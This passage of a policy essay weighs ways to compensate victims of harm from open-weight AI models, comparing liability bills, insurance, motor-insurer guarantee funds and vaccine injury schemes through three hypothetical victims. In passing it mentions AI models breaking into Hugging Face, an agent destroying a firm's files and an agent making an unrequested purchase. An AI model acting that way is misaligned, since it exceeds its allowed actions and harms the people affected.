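None of the three invented victims comes close to qualifying under the bill. The image model used on the teacher would be too small and specialised to count, whatever harm it did. The architects spent $60,000 rebuilding their files, and more than 16,000 practices would need to suffer the same loss to reach $1 billion. The patient has the most interesting claim, because a bad base model could hurt many people through different chatbots. If the $40 million of claims against the start-up all came from patients with losses like his, that would be 160 people. He would need another 340 seriously injured people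 before he had any rights under the bill, and he'd have no easy way to find out whether they existed.

The most prominent American proposal on open-weight liability would do nothing for the people most often harmed today. The institute designed the bill for a different problem, and someone drafting a bill to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic may reasonably not be concerned with deepfakes.

#### The argument over strict liability

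The bill arrived during a wider debate about AI liability, just after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argued that US tort law already had a suitable category for a risk that developers cannot fully remove. Several US senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

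In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) raises three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

Holding developers liable without proof of negligence may well not work. A catastrophe could easily cost more than a developer owns, and a company that can lose at most $500 million has little more reason to worry about a $50 billion disaster than about a $500 million one. A foreign developer with no American assets may not worry at all. Supporters can reply that requiring victims to prove negligence is even less likely to work. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary, points out that victims cannot see the evidence about design and testing because it is inside the companies.

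The concern about open-source AI is also serious, because a release can't be undone. In response, the institute proposes limiting liability to a handful of very large developers, to foreseeable harm and to five years. These limits should protect a university or a small start-up, but they do little to reassure a large company deciding whether to publish its best model.

The worry about customers' markets is presumably that if a developer has to pay for the harm a hospital's chatbot causes, it may prefer to run the chatbot itself, to control the risk and keep the profit. If anything, the bill would encourage this, because it exempts deployers and voids contracts that pass the cost on to them. It's hard to know how large the effect would be.

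Supporters of strict liability mostly appeal to fairness. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that it would shift risk from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from AI. Some critics of regulation also favor strict liability, as an alternative to safety rules. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but thinks it is a mistake to treat this as a reason not to regulate them.

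### Splitting the bill by market share

Courts have sometimes made companies pay when nobody could tell which one had caused the injury. The best-known example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1980. Judith Sindell developed cancer and blamed DES, a drug doctors had given her mother during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills.

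The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Any company that could prove it had not made the pills her mother took would not be liable, and each of the others would pay in proportion to its share of the market. In 1988 the same court added that a company owes only its own share, even if other makers are missing from the case.

If a victim wins $100,000 and the three companies in court have 50%, 30% and 10% of the market, they pay $50,000, $30,000 and $10,000. The remaining $10,000 goes unpaid, because the companies that had the last 10% are bankrupt or unknown. This is only roughly fair in any single case, since at least two of the three companies had nothing to do with the injury. It is fairer over thousands of cases, because the pills were all equally dangerous, so a company that sold half of them caused about half the cancers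 and pays about half the damages.

Some AI models are more dangerous than others. Suppose three image models account for all downloads, and 1,000 people a year each suffer $35,000 of harm like the teacher's, for a total of $35 million. The developer of model X filtered its training data carefully, while the developer of model Z did not.

| Model | Share of downloads | Share of harm | Pays by market share | Harm caused |
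|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 5% | $21 million | $1.75 million |
| Y | 30% | 25% | $10.5 million | $8.75 million |
| Z | 10% | 70% | $3.5 million | $24.5 million |

X's developer pays 12 times the harm its model caused, while Z's developer pays a seventh of the harm its model caused. If Z's developer pays for filtering that prevents every injury its model causes, it gets only $2.45 million of the $24.5 million benefit, and its competitors get the rest.

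In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns, partly because guns are not interchangeable and their makers did not all market them in the same way. With open-weight models, it is difficult even to define the market, because free models have no sales to count, one download can turn into a thousand copies, and a popular model may have hundreds of derivatives.

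Sindell's case also differs from the teacher's in a more basic way. Sindell knew what had hurt her and had a theory of why every maker was at fault, so she lacked only the name of the manufacturer. The teacher doesn't know who the user was, and unless she can show that the developers did something wrong, there are no damages to divide between them. A legislature could still adapt market-share liability by charging developers according to risk instead of downloads, but that charge would be a levy.

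### What insurance covers

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes to someone else. It can therefore help when the defendant has no money, but not when nobody can find the defendant or the defendant isn't liable. Insurers also usually refuse to pay for harm the policyholder caused on purpose. Even if the police found the man who made images of the teacher, and he had a generous household policy, it probably would not pay her.

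Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so it can be disputed whether they cover it. Insurers have started to settle the question, mostly by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. With the broadest one, a company's general liability policy no longer covers injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even broader exclusion, applying to almost any use of AI, for some of its management and professional liability policies.

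Other insurers see a business opportunity in covering AI. Since 2025 Armilla has sold cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when a chatbot or other AI tool performs worse than it should. Such a policy suits a deployer whose product the insurer can test. Insuring the developer of an open-weight model is much harder, because the insurer would have to predict what thousands of strangers will do with it.

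The new European rules may leave some businesses with less insurance cover than they think. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release from December, urged German insurance brokers to check their clients' existing policies for gaps.

Insurance could have substantially increased the patient's compensation in case C. If the start-up had bought a $5 million policy that covered bad medical advice, there would be $7 million to meet the $40 million of claims. The patient would receive $43,750 instead of $12,500, which is still less than a fifth of what he lost. General liability law, however, would not have required the start-up to buy the policy.

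The architects might do best by buying cyber insurance, which can pay to restore a company's data and replace some lost income even if no one knows who the attacker was. The teacher is unlikely to have similar coverage.

### Who is still unpaid

Without insurance of their own, the three victims have lost a total of $465,000. In the United States they can expect to recover about $12,500, all of it from the start-up's bankruptcy. In Europe the patient might recover everything, but only if the original developer acted commercially and released the model after 8 December 2026 with the defect already in it. The teacher and the architects would still get nothing in practice.

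Stricter liability for developers could narrow this gap, and lawmakers could write a version without the catastrophe thresholds. But developers would then have to pay for crimes someone else committed with a model that may have worked as intended. Legislatures might find it easier to keep treating the user as the wrongdoer and have a fund pay in the user's place, as they have long done for victims of hit-and-run and uninsured drivers.

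## Uninsured-motorist funds

Many countries have a guarantee fund that compensates people injured by uninsured or hit-and-run drivers. These funds are the closest working model for an AI victims' fund because they also cover harm caused by people who cannot be found or cannot pay.

The law requires every driver to buy liability insurance, which creates a large pool of premium payers. Some drivers still don't buy it, and others drive off after a crash. An uninsured-motorist fund pays their victims, then uses its right of recourse to try to recover the money from the driver. Insurers finance the fund through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers.

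### Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau

The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) has run the British fund since 1946. It is a non-profit company, and every insurer that sells motor policies in the UK must be a member. Its duties to victims come mostly from agreements with the transport secretary. MIB's *How we're run* lists 13 of these for Great Britain since 1988, including supplements, so the two sides change the terms fairly often.

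Separate agreements cover uninsured drivers and untraced ones. If the victim knows who the driver was, he sues the driver and names the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) as a second defendant. The MIB has to pay if the driver hasn't paid seven days after the money is due, although, according to its guidance, it often settles earlier to avoid expense and delay. In return, the victim signs over his claim against the driver.

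If nobody can identify the driver, the victim has no one to sue, so the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) investigates at its own expense. Under its agreement with the government on untraced drivers (MIB, 2017), it decides whether the driver would probably have been liable. If so, it pays what a court would have awarded. A victim who disagrees can appeal to an independent arbitrator.

The victim must help with the investigation and must report the crash to the police if the MIB reasonably asks. Earlier agreements set fixed time limits for reporting. MIB's *Modernising the Untraced Drivers Agreement* explains that the 2017 version dropped the limits but kept the duty to report, partly to discourage false claims. The MIB is a last resort, so a victim with his own insurance has to use that first.

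The rules on property are much stricter than those on injuries. If the vehicle is unidentified, the MIB pays for property damage only when someone in the same accident died, spent at least two nights in hospital or needed at least three outpatient sessions. It then deducts £400. The MIB's *Notes for guidance Untraced Drivers Agreement dated 28 February 2017* give fraud as the reason. Otherwise, anyone who reversed into a wall could blame a car that had driven off. Neither restriction applies if the victim has the number plate and only the driver is unknown. So a person with £3,000 of uninsured damage to his car gets the full amount if he has the number plate. If he doesn't, he gets £2,600 when the accident meets the death or injury condition and nothing when it doesn't.

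Injury claims can be fraudulent too. MIB describes a claim involving an untraced driver that grew to about £4 million, including the cost of long-term care. Surveillance then showed that the claimant's daily life did not match the reported limitations, and the claim failed.

### What the British fund costs

According to MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts*, the bureau received 8,206 new claims about uninsured drivers in 2024 and 14,712 about hit-and-run drivers. It settled more than 34,000 people's claims, many presumably made in earlier years, and paid out over £400 million. By the end of the year, settling a claim took 271 days, down from 320 at the start.

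To cover its costs, it levied £506.6 million from insurers, based on the amount and class of motor business each one wrote. Its database held about 42 million policies, so the levy came to roughly £12 per policy, or 2.3% of customers' premiums. If an insurer goes bankrupt, the others can be made to cover its share. The levy for 2026 is slightly higher, at £533.1 million.

The drivers at fault contribute very little. In its 2026 business plan, MIB expected to pay £456.3 million in claims and recover £18 million, or about £4 for every £100 paid. Most of these drivers are unknown or unlikely to have much money, which is why the victims needed a fund.

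The database is more useful for finding uninsured drivers before they hurt someone. In 2024 the MIB's enforcement programmes sent 961,844 letters to people suspected of having no insurance, and 627,053 of them then put it right. Claims against uninsured drivers have fallen from 25,000 a year in 2004 to about 9,000, although the MIB admits that progress has stalled in recent years. It blames this partly on the fixed penalty of £300, which is only about half the price of an average policy. (Whether compulsory insurance makes people drive more safely is a separate question.)

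### The rest of Europe

Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009) requires every EU country to have a similar body. The body must compensate victims of unidentified and uninsured vehicles at least up to the minimum that compulsory insurance would cover. Countries may refuse to pay for property damage by an unidentified vehicle, unless the body has paid someone for significant injuries in the same accident. Even then, they may deduct up to €500 from the payment for property damage. The British rules are similar because Britain was still an EU member when it wrote them.

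Some people don't buy insurance even when the law requires it. At the end of 2025, 211,371 vehicles on Irish roads were uninsured or unregistered, about 6.5% of the total, according to the Irish Examiner's *One in 15 vehicles on Irish roads uninsured or unregistered in 2025* (2026). AI models would probably be much harder to police than cars, which are large, have number plates and use public roads.

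Germany's fund, Verkehrsopferhilfe ("help for traffic victims"), is an association of motor insurers. It also pays when a driver hurts someone on purpose, because German liability insurers don't have to cover deliberate harm. It compensated victims of the 2016 lorry attack on a Berlin Christmas market. In Britain, a supplementary agreement between MIB (2017) and the government removed the exclusion for terrorism from the rules on uninsured drivers, and in 2024 the bureau spent £8.4 million on reinsurance against vehicle attacks. A fund for AI victims would also need to cover deliberate harm, since whoever made the images of the teacher in case A clearly meant harm.

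After a hit-and-run, the German fund pays for pain and distress only if the injury is especially serious, whereas the MIB follows the courts' approach to such damages. The teacher would probably do better under the British approach.

### The American alternative

Most American victims rely instead on the uninsured-motorist cover in their own car policy, which pays for injuries that an uninsured or hit-and-run driver causes. About 20 states require drivers to have it, and insurers in most of the others must at least offer it. Underinsured-motorist cover works similarly when the other driver's policy is too small.

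One in three US drivers was uninsured or underinsured in 2023, up ten percentage points from 2017, according to Insurance Research Council figures cited in The Zebra's *Hit by an uninsured driver?* The trade article *Uninsured driving climbs as premiums squeeze household budgets* (Rosanes, 2026) links the problem to the cost of insurance.

The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to find or charge the dangerous drivers, but protection depends on the insurance the victim bought. Someone with $100,000 of losses and $50,000 of cover gets $50,000. A pedestrian with no car may get nothing unless a relative's policy covers him, though a few states, including New York, have a small fund for such people.

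American insurers also worry about phantom cars. Many states let them reject a hit-and-run claim if the other car never touched the victim or their vehicle, though some make an exception if an independent witness saw the accident.

### Hacked self-driving cars

Britain and Japan have both worked out who should pay if a stranger hacks a self-driving car and it injures someone. This is probably the closest motor funds have come to dealing with unknown digital wrongdoers.

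In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays first if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Act has no exception for hacking, so a pedestrian should get paid even if nobody finds the hacker. An insurer can refuse to pay a policyholder who tampered with the software or failed to install a critical update, but it still has to pay the pedestrian. The Act may not apply if the hacker steers the car by remote control, because the car is then arguably not driving itself. The hacker might instead count as an untraced driver, in which case the claim would go to the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB).

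The Act does not give the victim of an *uninsured* self-driving car the same right. The MIB wants the government to close this gap and to give it a right to recover its costs from the manufacturer if a fault in the vehicle caused the crash. Otherwise, it argues, ordinary motorists will pay for failures of technology.

In Japan, the person who keeps a car is liable for most injuries it causes, but usually not if a thief was driving. In that case, a government programme compensates the victim. A transport ministry panel concluded in 2018 that the same rules should apply to hacked cars, unless the owner had neglected security, for instance by not installing updates. The programme pays only for death and injury, and most of its money comes from a charge on compulsory insurance premiums.

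A British victim hit by a hacked car would claim from the car's insurer, and a Japanese victim would claim from the state. Neither would need to know who the hacker is. But both know which car hit them, and car owners already pay for insurance.

A similar rule could work for AI agents that belong to a known business. If someone tricked a travel company's booking agent into emptying a customer's account, the company's insurer could pay the customer and then look for the culprit. The agent that attacked the architects in case B is different, because no one knows whose it was.

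### Transferring the design to open-weight models

The British scheme's method of paying victims could work for AI with some changes, but how it raises the money is much harder to copy.

| Part of the scheme | Cars in Britain | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to insure | Almost every driver | Nobody |
| Register of users | Number plates and a database of policies | None |
| Source of money | A levy on motor insurers | No equivalent policies to charge |
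| Evidence of harm | Injuries, vehicle damage, witnesses | Images, messages or server logs, which may not show that anyone used AI |
| Deciding fault | How did the missing driver drive? | What did the missing user tell the model to do? |
| Recourse | About £4 recovered per £100 paid | Probably even less |

A fund could use the MIB's procedure. It would investigate at its own expense, pay only if the missing person would probably have been liable, and let the victim appeal to an arbitrator. The teacher's claim would be fairly straightforward, because it is hard to imagine an innocent reason for posting those images. Dropping fixed deadlines for reporting to the police, as the MIB has done, would also help her, since a victim may not discover such images for months.

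The architects have a harder case. It is unclear whether anyone told the agent to destroy their files, so the fund would have to decide whether an unknown person had been careless with an unknown program. Even if it found carelessness, the architects would get nothing if the fund copied the British rule, which covers property damage only when someone was also hurt badly enough to need hospital treatment.

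The patient in case C fits the rules on *uninsured* drivers. He would sue the start-up, and when it failed to pay, the fund would pay him $250,000 and take over his claim in the bankruptcy. That claim is worth $12,500, so the fund would recover 5% of what it paid, which is close to the MIB's recovery rate.

Unlike driving, using an AI model requires no insurance, registration or number plate, so there is no pool of insured users to charge. Someone can download a model, disconnect from the internet and run it for years without appearing on any list. A compensation fund would have no premiums from which to collect £12 a head, and no way to identify users for a mailing like the motor scheme's 961,844 letters.

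#### The e-scooter problem

A motor fund can end up paying for injuries caused by people who contribute nothing to it, as happens with electric scooters in Britain. A privately owned e-scooter counts as a motor vehicle, so the law requires insurance to ride one on the road. Riding one there is also illegal, and in practice riders cannot buy the insurance. Their victims can claim from the MIB, so car owners pay. Brown (2026), in *Why Britain’s e-scooter limbo is costing lives and money*, blames six years of government dithering. Brown chairs a society of solicitors who represent accident victims and so have an interest in who pays.

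The MIB wants the government to create a new category for e-scooters, so that scooters that meet certain rules would need no insurance. This might be a sensible way to regulate them, but it could be bad for the people they hit. The MIB only has to pay where the law requires insurance, so without a special arrangement the victims would probably lose their claim on the fund as well.

When the European Union left many light electric vehicles out of its insurance rules, it confirmed that a country could still let victims of other motorised equipment claim from its motor fund. A fund can therefore compensate people harmed by users who have no duty to insure, if a government is willing to make somebody else pay. For scooters, motorists are an obvious choice because they use the same roads and already pay a levy. Open-weight models have no such obvious group. A government could charge developers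 or taxpayers, but the fund would then be an industry levy or a public benefit, no longer based on insurance.

### Compulsory cover for agent operators

A law could create the missing insurance pool by requiring liability insurance for anyone who runs an AI agent that can spend money, sign contracts or log in to other people's systems. Cloud companies, banks and websites could refuse to deal with agents that lack proof of insurance, which might be attached to the identifiers some people have proposed for agents. Insurers would then finance a fund for victims of uninsured agents.

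Suppose 500,000 operators buy policies, and uninsured or unidentified agents cause 400 successful claims a year, averaging $50,000. The fund needs $20 million a year, or a levy of $40 per policy. If half the operators then drop their insurance to save money, the levy doubles to $80, which gives the rest another reason to leave. The number of claims would probably rise too. Britain keeps this problem under control because it has about 1,800 policies for each new claim and because cameras can read number plates, whereas an agent running on someone's home computer is much harder to notice.

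Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the policies, and many have been excluding AI from ordinary business cover. If the law required insurance that nobody sold, small operators would be in the same position as scooter riders and would either stop or break the law. A government could make insurers share the worst risks, as some American states do for bad drivers, but this would make cover more expensive for everyone else.

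The insurance requirement would work best for businesses with customers and a bank account, and perhaps for careless hobbyists who want their agents to use ordinary websites. Criminals and many operators abroad would ignore it. The fund could still work, because it exists to compensate victims of people who ignore the law, but honest operators would have to pay more as more operators go uninsured.

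The teacher would still get nothing, because an image model that makes a picture on request is not an agent. Lawmakers could extend the duty to insure to everyone who runs any AI model, but millions of people would then have to insure models they use only for harmless tasks, such as writing poems.

The architects could benefit if the fund dropped the British restriction on property damage and covered lost data and contracts. The fund would also have to decide what proof to require that an AI agent was responsible. Many companies lose files to ordinary hackers each year and get no compensation, so if the fund paid only victims of agents, all of these companies would have a reason to blame an agent. The simplest solution is to pay for every such attack by an unknown person, but agent operators would then be paying for crimes that didn't involve agents.

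In case C, the health chatbot only answered questions, so a narrow law on agents would not have covered it. A broader law on commercial AI services would have required the start-up to buy insurance before it had any patients. The case is probably the strongest argument for compulsory cover, because the start-up was easy to find and lacked only the money to pay compensation.

### An add-on to household or cyber policies

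Another fix, based on the American approach, is for potential victims to form the insurance pool. Insurers could extend household policies and business cyber policies to cover AI harm caused by someone who is unknown or unable to pay. This requires no register of AI users. Some American insurers already sell households a similar product that pays for things like counselling after cyberbullying.

This coverage could be very cheap. If 1,000 people a year had injuries like the teacher's, as in the earlier example, and each received $20,000 after a check that costs $1,000, the total would be $21 million a year. Spread over 10 million household policies, that is $2.10 per policy, before the insurers' own costs and profit.

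That price depends on almost everyone having the cover. If it is optional, the people most likely to need it will be the most likely to buy it. Suppose only 500,000 households buy it, but they include 300 of the 1,000 victims. The cost is then $6.3 million, or $12.60 per household, six times the price when almost everyone is covered. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the cover a standard part of every household policy, much as some states do with uninsured-motorist cover.

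Insurers would need to catch people who fake images of themselves, just as they need to catch drivers who blame a crash on a car that never existed. They could ask for a police report, the original links and evidence of financial losses, such as therapy bills. Paying only for documented costs would remove most of the profit from a fake claim, but genuine victims would get nothing for their distress.

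With a $25,000 limit, the teacher would get $25,000 of her $35,000 loss. The architects could already buy cyber insurance that covers much of their loss, so an add-on would mainly help them if their policy excluded attacks by AI. The patient would need the equivalent of underinsured-motorist cover. If that paid up to $100,000, he would have $112,500 including his share of the bankruptcy, less than half of what he lost.

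People without a policy would still not be covered, and they are often the least able to afford a loss. Many tenants have no household insurance, and small firms often have no cyber insurance. A state could add a small fund for them, as New York does for accident victims, but it would again have to find someone to pay for it.

The arrangement is also unfair because potential victims pay for their own compensation, while the people who make and misuse the models pay nothing. Nearly all the deepfake models in the Oxford researchers' sample depicted women, so an insurer that priced the cover by risk would charge women more. EU law forbids insurers to set different prices for men and women, but in many other places women could pay more for a risk that strangers create.

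## Vaccine injury schemes

Vaccine injury schemes pay even when everyone took proper care, unlike a motor fund, which pays in place of a driver who was at fault. A similar scheme might therefore help victims who would lose a case against an AI developer. The best-known example is the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), which also restricts lawsuits against vaccine makers. Several proposals for AI borrow from it.

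### A bargain to keep vaccines on the market

In the late 1970s and 1980s, sensational television programmes about injured children helped set off a wave of vaccine lawsuits. Some manufacturers left the market and the rest raised their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing from the American health policy organisation KFF. Congress worried about shortages, so it passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986.

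Under the Act, injured people can claim from the government without proving that anyone was careless. In return, they generally cannot sue a manufacturer, or the doctor or nurse who gave the vaccine, for more than $1,000 until they have gone through the programme. Even then, the Act rules out most claims over unavoidable side effects, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains.

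A tax on vaccines pays for the awards. Rizek (2025), in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, gives the rate as $0.75 for each disease that a dose prevents, so a flu vaccine is taxed $0.75 and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine $2.25.

### Following a claim

Suppose a woman has a flu jab and wakes the next morning unable to lift her arm. Seven months later it still hurts. She files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims, naming the health secretary as the defendant instead of the manufacturer. Government medical staff review her records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government.

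Proving that the vaccine caused the injury would normally be the hardest part. The programme makes this easier with an injury table, which lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon the first symptom must appear. For flu vaccines, the table includes a shoulder injury that starts within 48 hours. Her injury matches, so the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause, such as a fall.

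If the pain had started three weeks later, she would have to prove causation herself, which usually means hiring experts. She would need a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause the injury, a logical sequence of events showing that it did, and a plausible interval between vaccination and injury.

A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, decides the claim. An award can cover the claimant's medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. If a vaccine kills someone, the estate receives a fixed $250,000. The programme also pays the claimant's lawyer, even if the claim fails, as long as the claimant acted in good faith and had a reasonable basis for the claim. The lawyer cannot take a share of the award.

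A claimant can reject the award and sue the manufacturer. She can also leave the programme if the special master has not decided within 240 days. If she accepts the award, she gives up her right to sue over the same injury.

### What the programme pays and costs

People filed 30,096 petitions between 1988 and August 1, 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that administers the programme. Of the 26,670 decided, almost exactly half succeeded. Claimants have done much better recently, winning 1,049 of the 1,307 cases decided in fiscal year 2025, or 80%.

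KFF suggests that part of the improvement came from the health department adding shoulder injuries to the injury table in 2017. But the success rate was already 78% in 2015, according to the agency's yearly figures, so the addition can't explain all of it. The older average also looks low because the programme dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in 2011 and 2012, when it cleared a backlog of claims that vaccines had caused autism, for which it had found no credible evidence.

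The programme is faster than many lawsuits, but a decision still takes two to three years on average. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) gives a median of 777 days for recent settlements, and the slowest took ten years. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025. The law allows only eight special masters, so each had more than 400 of them.

Legal costs have also become a large part of the programme's spending. In fiscal year 2025 the programme paid $142.9 million to claimants and $63.8 million for lawyers' fees and expenses, or 45 cents in legal costs for every dollar paid to claimants, up from about 10 cents ten years earlier. One reason is that the average award fell from about $402,000 to $138,000 over the same period, and a small claim can need nearly as much legal work as a large one.

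Legal costs were about $61,000 for each successful claim, which is more than the $35,000 that the teacher in case A lost. An AI compensation fund for claims of her size would need a much simpler process than a court.

The trust fund held $4.70 billion at the end of November 2025. In fiscal year 2025 the programme spent $314 million, while the tax brought in only $131 million and interest on the fund's investments brought in $169 million. A new AI fund would have no such savings to earn interest on, so its levy would have to cover the full cost from the start.

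### A fight over the injury table

The table determines which claims are easy to win, so people fight over what goes on it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has called the programme a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption", without giving evidence. He has also argued that it should cover more conditions, including autism, though research has found no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism.

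Adding a common condition to the injury table could quickly empty the fund. Big Cities Health Coalition's *Letter to ACCV on VICP* (2025), sent to the programme's advisory commission, warned that up to 48,000 children could qualify if autism were added. A rough estimate presented at the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026) assumed $100,000 for each of the 5.4 million Americans with autism, a total of $540 billion, which is more than 100 times what the fund holds. Most of those people would probably never qualify, but paying the same amount to just the 48,000 children would cost $4.8 billion.

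A health secretary might also try to shrink the programme. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, stopped recommending six vaccines for all children, including the one for flu. A federal court suspended the change in March, and the government appealed in April. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) considers what might happen if the new schedule took effect and the secretary then removed flu vaccines from the table. People injured by them could no longer claim from the programme. Manufacturers would lose their protection from lawsuits but would probably still owe the tax, because only Congress can repeal it. It is unclear whether the secretary has the power to remove flu vaccines, which account for about two-thirds of the programme's decided petitions from 2006 to 2024.

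In October 2026 Kennedy began a wider effort to document health problems reported after vaccination, but the table still listed 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. An AI fund with a similar table would face the same pressure from both directions, with less medical research to settle the arguments.

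### Two schemes that rarely pay

Americans who believe a COVID-19 vaccine injured them must use the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which Congress created in 2005 for products used in public health emergencies, instead of the VICP. In Britain, the Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme covers COVID-19 vaccines along with many older ones. Both programs pay a tiny share of claimants.

| | VICP (US) | CICP (US) | Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme (UK) |
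|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special master, with appeals to judges | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court | Doctor, with an appeal to a tribunal |
| Injury table | Yes | Not for COVID-19 vaccines | No |
| Claimant's lawyer | Programme usually pays | Claimant pays | Claimant pays |
| Time limit | Usually three years from first symptom | One year from vaccination | Usually six years from vaccination for adults |
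| Payment | Medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain | Medical costs and lost income, but nothing for pain | £120,000 or nothing |
| Suing the maker | After using the programme, with limits | Almost never | Yes |
| Successful claims | 80% of decisions in fiscal year 2025 | 1.9% of all decisions to June 2026 | About 1.4% of COVID-19 decisions to October 2025 |

The success rates are hard to compare directly. Most VICP claimants have lawyers, who are paid only for reasonable claims and so will turn away hopeless ones. Many people filed COVID-19 claims when suspicion of the vaccines was intense, so a larger share of those claims may have been weak.

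The effects of procedure and proof are easier to separate in the CICP's own records. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that by June 1, 2026, the programme had decided 8,004 claims and found only 149 eligible. It rejected 3,081 because the claimant did not send the required medical records and 2,673 because the claimant missed the deadline. So nearly three-quarters of the refusals had nothing to do with whether the product had caused an injury. Lawyers could probably have prevented some of these refusals, but the CICP doesn't pay legal fees.

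The standard of proof also matters. The CICP requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" of a direct link, which may not exist yet for a new vaccine. Of the claims that reached a medical decision, 149, or about 8%, succeeded. Staff rejected the other 1,682 because the evidence was insufficient or the claimant did not have a covered injury.

The British scheme has a lower standard, requiring only that the vaccine probably caused the disability. But the disability must also be severe, which means at least 60% on an official scale, according to NHSBSA's *Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme COVID-19 claim volumes and outcomes*. The payment is £120,000 at 60% and nothing at 59%.

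In *Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme*, an answer to a parliamentary question, health minister Dalton (2026) reported 22,079 COVID-19 claims and 237 payments by October 3, 2025. Most unsuccessful claims failed on causation. Another ministerial answer, published by Parallel Parliament as *Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme*, reported that the scheme refused 3,419 claims on that ground in the six months to September 2025. In the same period, the scheme accepted that a vaccine had caused the disability in 69 cases, but 54 of those people received nothing because they were not disabled enough to qualify. An earlier release from the NHSBSA, the health service agency that runs the scheme, listed 537 refusals for insufficient disability in total, including 222 for people assessed as more than 20% disabled.

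Ministers promised in October 2026 to reform the scheme after criticism from the official COVID-19 inquiry, Cedar News reported in *Covid vaccine compensation scheme set for overhaul after Inquiry criticism* (2026).

If the patient in case C proved that the chatbot's advice caused his collapse, rules like the VICP's would cover his $250,000 in hospital bills and lost wages, and perhaps pay him something for pain. Under rules like the British ones, he would get nothing if he recovered well enough to go back to work. The teacher would almost certainly get nothing either, since few people would call her 60% disabled.

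### Proposals for AI

The law professor Tracy Pearl made an early proposal of this kind in *Compensation at the Crossroads* (2019). Pearl drew on existing compensation funds, including the VICP, to argue for a no-fault fund for people hurt in crashes of fully autonomous vehicles. Without one, victims would need costly experts to show what went wrong in the software.

Cars are well suited to such a fund. Every car has a manufacturer, and a government can tax its sale much as it taxes a dose of vaccine. A crash also leaves a damaged car, often with a detailed log of what the software was doing. None of this is true of an image model that a stranger runs at home.

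Two papers apply the vaccine model to regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies test new technology under supervision and with temporary exemptions from some laws. *Who Foots the Bill?* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed no-fault fund for people harmed by AI systems during these tests. It argues that a government that supervises the experiment and relaxes the law for it shares responsibility for the result. A shorter companion paper, *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025), adds that strict liability would not solve the problem either, because harm from AI can be spread across many people and have many causes.

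This is a good argument for sandboxes, but only part of it applies to open-weight models. Most governments have no role in approving a release, so it is hard to call them jointly responsible for the harm. Sandbox tests also have a named company, a start date and usually a limited group of users, so a fund would know roughly what it was insuring. Still, Tran's point about causes that are hard to untangle applies even more strongly to a model that several strangers have modified.

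Haykel, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats immunity and no-fault compensation as separate policies. A company earns immunity from lawsuits by accepting outside audits and publishing information about its systems. One reason to want no-fault compensation is that an agent can cause harm even when its maker was not grossly careless, as happened when OpenAI's Operator bought eggs.

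The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) combines the two policies, but manufacturers get legal immunity because their vaccine is listed on the Vaccine Injury Table and they pay the vaccine excise tax, not because they pass audits.

All five of Haykel's real examples involve an identifiable company. In one, an Air Canada chatbot gave a grieving passenger the wrong rules for a discount, and he took the airline to a tribunal and won. A no-fault scheme might have paid him sooner, but he did not need one to find a defendant. Finding a defendant is often the main problem when an open-weight model causes harm.

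### Would the vaccine model work for open weights?

Vaccines have known makers, and the government can count the doses they sell. Medical records show who received which vaccine and when, and researchers can compare millions of people to find which injuries become more common after vaccination. Open-weight models often have no sales to count and no records of who used them, and they change so quickly that researchers might identify a pattern of injuries only after most people had switched to newer models.

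All vaccine manufacturers pay the same rate of tax, and petitioners claim against the government, so an award doesn't depend on which company is to blame. An AI fund with pooled money could likewise pay a victim without determining whose model caused the harm.

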